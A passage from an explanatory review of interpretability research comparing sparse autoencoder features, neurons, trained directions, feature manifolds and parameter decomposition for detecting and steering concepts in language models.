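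One of those eight tasks was to recognise sentences that contain the phrase "living room". A feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. These results refute the claim that the feature stands for living rooms, but not the narrower claim that it detects an English phrase. Detecting that phrase may well be a step in the network's processing.

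The features did help to find errors in the data. A feature that responds to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It did considerably better than logistic regression on sentences where a vote among three language models went against the original label, but logistic regression had also exposed the labelling problem. In another dataset, a punctuation feature revealed that AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and logistic regression led to the same discovery.

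An earlier Anthropic study had reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers. It pooled each feature over all the tokens of a text, and when Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAEs outperformed the competing classifiers rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then had the competing classifiers learn which tokens to weight most, and the share fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an informal account of the project, says that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong alternative.

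In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes on prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. That decision was sensible, but the result is weaker evidence about the network's parts. The model may contain many narrower concepts related to harmful intent but no single feature for all of them, whereas a probe can combine whatever correlates with the label.

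### Choosing features by their effects

The replies to *AxBench* mostly concern how to choose features for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a feature's description is usually based on the text that activates it, so it may not match the feature's effect on the output.

Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when multiplied directly by the matrix that produces the model's predictions. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score is roughly how much amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of the listed token that the steered model ranks highest.

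Few features in the Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

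Arad and colleagues then ran the *AxBench* steering test on the larger model and discarded features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
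| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original figures. But their own run without the filter scored much higher than those figures, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the grading model was inconsistent. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Each concept came with one feature, so the filter also seems to remove concepts along with features. The scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all the concepts, so the filtered method has an advantage if the concepts it skips are the harder ones.

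Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels to choose features instead. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. They present this tuning as a departure from *AxBench*, which they say used one strength for all features. However, Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength independently for every concept in *AxBench*.

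The study's SAE features still steered less well than prompting, although its subtitle says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The study also doesn't establish a new ranking of the other methods, because the LoRA scores came from the original 500 concepts, while the new scores came from concepts that Jørgensen and Hansen had selected for having a matching feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made little difference, although it is central to Arad and colleagues' method. Perhaps carefully matching features to human labels already removes most of the features that the output score would reject.

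Even a good ranking of features may not pick out the best set to steer with together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering under any of the ranking methods tested. In another experiment, the researchers kept the top half of a selected set and replaced the rest with a random draw from features ranked somewhat lower or nearby. Some of these partly random sets worked better than the original.

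### Features made from groups of neurons

The algebra at the start suggests another option, which is to build features out of neurons from the beginning. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, record the hidden activations of an MLP layer on many tokens and arrange them in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then look for two smaller matrices such that

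$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, written as a list of weights on neurons, of which only the largest are kept. The entries of $Y$ give how active each feature is on each token. Multiplying a column $z$ by $W_{out}$ gives a direction in the residual stream, so every feature translates exactly into weights on neurons.

With 100 features per layer, these neuron groups steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B better than SAE features did at every layer tested, and often at least as well as difference in means. They were about as good as SAEs for detection. One comparison used an SAE with the same number of features, trained on the same activations, so the advantage isn't just due to different training data. But 100 features is very few for an SAE, and it isn't known whether the method works with thousands.

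Shafran and colleagues also usefully controlled steering strength by adjusting each vector until it changed the model's output probabilities by a set amount, measured as KL divergence. They used the same seven amounts for every method. But for each feature they reported the best result over all seven amounts and both signs, apparently without separate test data, so the scores are probably too high for all methods.

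The features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the model's raw scores for all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other days. The separation was not always this clean, since amplifying Saturday's neurons also raised the score for "Sunday" by 0.7. A dictionary with one feature for each day and a list of single neurons can both describe the layer accurately, but the dictionary would hide the shared core and the list would not show which neurons act together.

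### Does success show that a unit is real?

A direction trained to steer may work because the network doesn't normally use it. Suppose the activations on ordinary text are always $(a, 0)$, where $a$ varies, and the later layers compute the score for some word as $x_1 + 3x_2$. Among vectors of length 1, adding about $(0.32, 0.95)$ raises the score most, by 3.16. Adding $(1, 0)$, the direction in which ordinary activations vary, raises it by only 1. Someone who judged units by how well they steer would therefore choose a direction mostly along the second coordinate, which is zero on all ordinary text.

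Ablation would expose the mistake, because deleting the second coordinate changes nothing on ordinary text. High steering scores therefore show that the network responds to a direction, but showing that the network uses the direction without steering requires evidence from unsteered text. Methods such as ReFT-r1 and LoReFT train directly on text that contains the concept, so their directions need this check more than features found without labels do. A trained direction could still coincide with one the network uses, and *AxBench* does not show that these directions are artificial.

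Failure is no better evidence that a unit is wrong, because a test of an SAE feature also tests its description, the procedure that selected it and the strength at which researchers applied it. The "primary" feature is poor at making a model write about primary schools, but it may still be a good account of how layer 8 recognises a word. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the network's true features might give only a mild advantage in classification, because ordinary probes already work well.

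Artificial data provides more direct evidence against learned features, because researchers know the true features and can check whether an SAE recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of the four SAE designs it tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well with mostly wrong units, although features may be easier or harder to recover in real networks.

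Usefulness bears on correctness when two accounts predict different effects of the same change. If one researcher says that a feature makes the model write about hair and another says that it only detects the word "hair", they disagree about substance. Amplifying the feature can show who is right, because both have said in advance what they expect. A higher average score over 500 concepts doesn't show whether networks consist of learned features or of neurons, since neither claim implies any particular score.

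### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Measuring how much the unit itself contributes would require giving every method the same model, layer, token positions, concepts and labelled examples, and counting a concept as a failure when a method finds no suitable unit for it. If difference in means gets 144 labelled examples, the same 144 should be available for choosing a neuron, a group of neurons or a dictionary feature. Wu and colleagues used the same labelled examples to choose SAE features, which nearly closed the gap in detection but not in steering.

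Selection is harder to equalise, because a dictionary provides tens of thousands of candidates and difference in means provides one. Having more candidates raises the chance of picking one that works only on the examples used to choose it, so the final score must come from other examples. Neurons should be among the candidates, but most of these studies leave them out. This is a serious gap because, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, Chaudhary and Geiger had already found that neurons separated facts about geography better than SAE features did in a small model.

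Results also depend on which SAE dictionary is used. Most of the SAE steering results come from Gemma Scope, and *AxBench* steered the chat version of its smaller model using SAEs trained on the base version. In the deletion experiments by Cho and colleagues, effects differed more between SAE families than between model sizes within one family, so a ranking that holds for one family may not hold for another.

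Methods should be compared at steering strengths that change the output equally, since a vector of length 10 may have a large effect in one direction and none in another. Matching the KL divergence, as Shafran and colleagues did, is a reasonable way to do this. One can then compare how much of the change affected the intended concept and how much affected everything else. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made responses follow instructions less well under every method. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found the same trade-off. Amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, but lowered its performance on several standard tests, even when the inputs were safe.

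If a neuron group, a dictionary feature and a trained direction still differed under these conditions, one could compare their vectors. Two methods that produce nearly the same vector give nearly the same intervention, even if it has a different name in each. If the vectors differ, ablating each one on ordinary text would show which of them the network depends on without steering.

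## Dictionaries that divide the same activations differently

Even two dictionaries of the same kind can divide the same activations differently. Before training an SAE, a researcher chooses its size and a random starting point. Neither choice depends on what the network computes, so on the realist view described earlier, neither should make much difference to the features.

### The same training with another random seed

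Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires first pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of features met this standard. For two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

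Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

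Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. This share fell as seeds were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local minima of the training loss.

The amount of disagreement depends on the settings. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. SAE features can therefore be reproducible, but the lower overlap between larger dictionaries is a reason to doubt that a big enough dictionary will settle on the true features.

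Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each feature across 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule.

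### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary alters its features in more systematic ways. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it became three features, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. (Some researchers who divide up the weights instead claim that their components don't split.)

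Splitting a feature does not necessarily create a substantive disagreement. Someone using the larger dictionary can express "base64" as any of the three features being active. The two sides disagree only if one also claims that the network treats all base64 text alike.

Absorption is a more serious problem. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion", but the general feature does not respond to "lion". Training can favour this because it lowers the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. Suppose the network stores "starts with L" along $(1, 0)$ and "lion" along $(0, 1)$, so the activations are $(1, 0)$ for "lamp" and $(1, 1)$ for "lion". A dictionary with these two directions needs both features for "lion", with a total activity of 2. If the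 second feature instead has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, it can reproduce "lion" by itself, with an activity of 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly.

In the second dictionary, the "starts with L" feature does not activate on "lion". A researcher who ablates this feature to remove information about first letters will leave that information in place for "lion". So the description "active on words that start with L" is wrong, even though the dictionary reconstructs the activations without error.

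### Is there a smallest feature?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether some dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. It compares eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

A procedure called stitching tests whether a larger dictionary contains anything new by inserting one of its features into the smaller dictionary. Suppose the activations are $(3, 1)$ and the small dictionary reconstructs them as $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of 1. Adding a feature that supplies $(0, 1)$ removes the error, so that feature is novel. Adding a feature that supplies another $(3, 0)$ gives $(6, 0)$ and raises the error to 10. That feature duplicates one already in the small dictionary, so it has to replace the old version rather than be added alongside it.

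Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified features as novel or overlapping by their cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller dictionary. They could then move in steps from the dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping the overlapping ones. Each step reduced the error on average, so the small dictionaries were incomplete. For example, one novel feature responds to "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's.

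Large dictionaries have the opposite fault, since many of their features seem to be compounds. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one and is therefore sparser.

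To look for compounds in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 features from 49,152 directions, with about four features active for each direction. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five descriptions in 73% of cases, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled features of a small dictionary trained directly on the network's activations.

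But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include something that its listed parts leave out. We also can't tell from the directions alone whether later layers use the compound as a whole or only its parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. It could exist even if a larger dictionary misses it. The network in their coloured-shapes example has six basic features, but the larger dictionary misses them because the sparsity penalty favours compounds.

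### Equal error and different claims

The dictionaries of six and nine features both rebuild every coloured shape exactly, but dictionaries with equal error on familiar inputs can still differ in substance on new ones. Suppose the training data had contained no green triangles, so that the larger dictionary had only eight features. The dictionary of six could still represent a green triangle as "green" plus "triangle". The dictionary of eight would need "green square" plus "blue triangle" minus "blue square", which is impossible because SAE features can't have negative activations.

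In other cases, rival dictionaries have no substantive disagreement. For example, suppose a set of activations lies on the unit circle. One dictionary has three arrows of length 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point on the circle is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the arrows in either dictionary. The point at 60 degrees is the sum of two arrows in the first dictionary and a single arrow in the second. The closest arrows from the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so under a cutoff of 0.7 the dictionaries would have no features in common.

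If the network uses every position on the circle, the dictionaries have *cut one continuous object at different places* and differ only in wording. We would then expect both sets of features to span the same plane, and the output to change gradually as we move round the circle. The dictionaries may instead have *found different subsets of the network's features* because neither is large enough to hold them all. In that case, adding an unmatched feature from one dictionary to the other should reduce both the reconstruction error and the output divergence. The unmatched features may also *fit structure the network doesn't use*. If so, ablating them should leave the output unchanged, even when similar features that might compensate are ablated too.

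Results from GPT-2 provide some evidence that dictionaries divide the same activations differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that reappeared in at most 5% of runs, were concentrated in a region of the residual stream with fewer effective dimensions than the region of the stable features. The region was much the same from run to run, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. But the region still had about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, compared with 80% for stable features, so it constrains the features far less than the plane of the circle does.

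The same study suggests that the network makes little use of the unstable features. Because these features are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing them still had only a modest effect on the model's prediction loss, much smaller than the effect of removing the stable ones. Language models described 39% of the unstable features in terms of substrings, compared with 11% of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues note that SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produce features with plausible descriptions, so these descriptions can't show that the network uses a feature.

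They also pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief training it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This makes it harder to argue that the unstable features in any single run are indispensable. But longer training made some of the chosen features less reproducible, so directions that vary between runs may still help with reconstruction. (In the transcoders discussed earlier, most of the features that returned after retraining matched single neurons when training used TopK.)

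### Groups of features that tile a curve

A continuous object should also show up in which features are active together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold, the mathematical term for a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional relative. A small fixed group of features can span the space that contains the manifold, and the whole group is then active together. Each feature can instead cover its own stretch of the manifold, so that when one is active the others are not. Or many redundant features can overlap, which gives a mixture of both patterns.

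To detect these patterns they borrowed a model from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and −1 when it is not. They fitted

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active in general. $J_{ij}$ is then positive if two features are active together more often than their frequencies and their links to other features would predict, and negative if they avoid each other.

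Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found the mixed pattern. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so were active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade. Grouping features by $J$ recovered sets for temperature, colour and political bias, and a set for measurement uncertainty that nobody had been looking for. Grouping them by the similarity of their decoder directions did not work, because two features can belong to the same curve yet point in quite different directions.

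They suggest that dictionaries from different seeds may be equally valid ways of covering the same curves. One could test this directly by checking whether the same groups of features reappear in another run even when the individual features don't. They also argue that the curves explain why steering with single features often works badly, since pushing along one feature moves the activations off the curve. When they instead moved Llama's activations from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday", the output probabilities changed smoothly.

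### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed comparison of features with a curve concerns line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a language model trained on them learns to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which, with the space before it, would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model has to start a new line. The word "tin" would fit, because it would bring the line to only 46.

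Tokens don't include character counts, so the model has to compute them. Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that track the number of characters so far in the line. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and the ranges become wider further along the line.

They then averaged the activations after layer 2 for every count from 1 to 150. These 150 vectors lie on a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

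A curve can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish while all the vectors stay about the same length. The model can also rotate the curve. A straight line would be simpler, and a linear regression does predict the count very accurately from the activations, but on a line the vector for 150 would have to be very long to keep 41 and 42 distinguishable.

### Turning one curve towards another

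The model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the newline tokens on a second curve. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much the earlier token contributes. In the residual stream, the two curves line up only weakly, and their cosine similarity peaks at about 0.25, where the count equals the width. The matrices of certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, raise this peak to almost 1 and shift it to where the count is slightly below the width.

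In a two-dimensional illustration, each count and each width is a point on a circle, at 3 degrees per character, so a width of 50 is at 150 degrees. The head rotates the counts forward by 30 degrees, or ten characters.

| Characters so far | Angle after rotation | Dot product with a width of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60° | 0 |
| 20 | 90° | 0.5 |
| 40 | 150° | 1 |
| 50 | 180° | 0.87 |

The dot product peaks ten characters before the end of the line. With a width of 30, the same rotation makes it peak at a count of 20. If count and width were single numbers, their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

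One boundary head isn't enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku has several, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Late in the model, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

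Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening. Ablating the subspace that contains the count curve raised the prediction loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by replacing activations $a$ with

$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they made the replacement only within the six dimensions of the curve.

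Another test used the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of changes to computer code. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@" in such lists. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it there too, which disrupted the prediction of a newline. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

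### Ten features or one curve?

These interventions support the claim that Haiku uses the six-dimensional subspace to count. They aren't evidence for the curve over the features, since both describe activations in that subspace. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two as dual descriptions of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the activities of the ten features fully describe the count, and so does a position on the curve. But Gurnee and colleagues say the features impose a "complexity tax", because they break one simple operation into many small interactions.

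The curve explains several things that a list of features leaves as separate facts. A boundary head described in features is a table of connections between each count feature and each width feature, whereas the curve description reduces it to one rotation, which also predicts what the head will do at other widths. The curve also explains why neighbouring features have similar directions, those further apart have negative cosine similarities, and those further apart still have positive ones again. Packing a strongly curved line into a few dimensions produces this pattern. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others, because the output needed more curvature than a single head could supply.

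The features have other advantages. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to do without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model distinguishes line width from character count. Drawing the curve requires knowing which quantity to plot. Features also connect the count to parts of the computation for which nobody has a curve, such as the model's plan to write "aluminum", and show which of these parts mattered on a particular prompt.

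The two descriptions also differ in which states they allow. The list of features allows those for 20 and for 120 characters to be active together, but no single point on the curve corresponds to that combination, so the curve explains why ordinary text shouldn't produce it. If some confusing prompt did produce it, perhaps one containing "@@", the features could describe the state and the curve would need to be amended. The descriptions also differ slightly at the kinks, between the peaks of two features, where the vector rebuilt from features doesn't quite match the one on the curve. Inserting each vector into the model would show which better preserves its predictions. Otherwise, choosing between ten features and one curve is mostly a matter of convenience.

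### Seven features in Gemma that follow neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features also split according to the line's width. It is surprising that different dictionaries would divide a curve in the same places if they could divide it anywhere.

A result from another model suggests one possible reason. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B and found eight with a clear peak at some position in the line. Seven of them each rose and fell with the activation of a single neuron. Most of the seven also matched their neuron's weights, but one matched its neuron only in how it responded to position.

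In Gemma, then, the neurons themselves may divide the line into overlapping ranges, which the transcoder largely copies. The transcoder's ranges would then reflect the network and should reappear after retraining. This may not hold for Haiku, where attention heads build most of the count curve in the early layers and nobody has published a similar comparison with neurons. The exception in Gemma shows that a similar response curve is weaker evidence than matching weights, since two units can peak at the same position for different reasons.

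### How a dictionary's design limits what it can find

The type of SAE also affects how it divides the activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes what each type assumes about them. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If one concept lies on a small circle and another on a larger circle around it, no ReLU feature can be active on the whole small circle without also being active on part of the large one. TopK SAEs can separate concepts by angle, but they use the same number of active features for every token, so they are poorly suited to mixing concepts that need one dimension with concepts that need several, such as the days of the week.

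Hindupur and colleagues conclude that switching to another type of SAE can reveal some concepts and hide others. They also built an SAE that allows for both properties, and it found concepts the other types had missed. Bhalla and colleagues saw the effect of these assumptions in Llama, where TopK features divided the space around the days of the week by angle and ReLU features divided it with straight boundaries. So when two dictionaries of different types disagree, their designs may be the reason.

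Curves can also use up a dictionary's capacity. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of features divided the circle more finely. An SAE might therefore keep subdividing a common curve instead of representing rarer concepts.

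They made this precise with a simple model. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ features represent it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of $N$ features represents grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}} .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary 10,000 times as large would represent only 1,000 times as many concepts. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

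Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. When the points in their experiments varied in length as well as direction, the SAEs stopped subdividing early. If subdivision happens on a large scale, many features in the dictionary should have a neighbour with a cosine similarity close to 1.

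## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

The dictionaries discussed so far divide a network's activations. Parameter decomposition divides its weights, which, unlike activations, don't change with the input. Its developers expect the resulting pieces to explain three things that activation dictionaries handle badly: computations spread over several attention heads, the effects of editing a model's weights, and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

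### Pieces that add up to the network

The first section split the $W_{in}$ of the toy layer, which chooses between "are" and "is", into two pieces. Each piece is a column times a row:

$$W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row is the piece's read direction and the column is its write direction. The first piece reads the coordinate that is 1 for a plural subject and writes $(3, 1)$ to the two neurons. On "The teacher" that coordinate is 0, so removing the first piece doesn't change the layer's output. On "The teachers" the layer needs both pieces. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind apart from zero.

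The components of a good decomposition should add up to the network's weights. Only a few should be needed on any one input, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output. Each component should also be simple, since otherwise the whole network would count as a single perfect component.

The earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), made every component as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (June 2025) switched to rank-one pieces and tested them by removing random amounts of each, mostly in toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues from Goodfire and the research programme MATS introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which also searches for the most damaging removals. They call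 the rank-one pieces subcomponents and have a procedure to group them into larger components, but they seldom needed it. Below, "component" means a single rank-one piece.

### Removing parts in any combination

Suppose a network's output is 2, and one part adds 3 to it while another subtracts 3. Removing both parts leaves the output at 2, so both would count as unneeded under a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together. But removing only the first gives −1, and removing only the second gives 5, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

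Without this rule, a decomposition can simply memorise its inputs. Here is another way to split the toy layer's matrix:

$$W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This split is a lookup table with one entry per sentence. The first piece alone gives the correct neuron activations on "The teachers", $(4, 3)$, and the second alone gives the correct $(1, 2)$ on "The teacher". The split looks better than the original, which needed two pieces for the plural, because each sentence seems to need only one. But the second and third pieces seem unneeded on "The teachers" only because they cancel. If we remove only the third, the neurons become $(5, 5)$ and the output drops from 1 to 0.

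The same rule should prevent feature splitting. If a decomposition replaced one component with many narrow ones and marked only one as needed on each input, leaving any of the others on would distort the output.

### How the adversarial method works

The method writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $v_c$ is the read direction of component $c$, $u_c$ is its write direction, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

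A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives each component an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The importance determines how far a test may weaken the component. Its strength in the test is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. The remainder always has importance 0. The model then runs with the weakened components in place of its own matrices, and training penalises the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original model's output.

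Since nobody can try every combination of strengths, the method samples them in two ways. It draws some values of $r_c$ at random and finds others with an adversary, a search that uses gradient ascent to change the values step by step to increase the divergence. In the example with +3 and −3, random strengths change the output by 1 on average, while the worst choice changes it by 3. With thousands of components, the gap can be far larger. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, a later search could find strengths that made the output worse than random.

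Two more penalties keep the description short and the components simple. One grows with the total importance of all components. The other grows roughly as $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens on which a component is important, so it grows slightly faster than $s$. Suppose a component serves two unrelated purposes and is important on 8 tokens, 4 for each purpose. Its second penalty is $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$. Splitting it into two components, each important on 4 tokens, lowers the total to $2 \cdot 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. The split doesn't change the first penalty, because the total importance is 8 either way.

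Requiring a decomposition to resist the adversary completely would be too strict. For example, 100 circuits that are inactive on some input might still each add a little noise to the output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise cancels, and most people would say that the network isn't using these circuits. But an unrestricted adversary could remove the 50 negative ones and change the output by 5. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

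### A language model in ten thousand pieces

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They allowed 38,912 components for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and 9,972 of these were still in use after training. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of components, all without the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

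| Components in use | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

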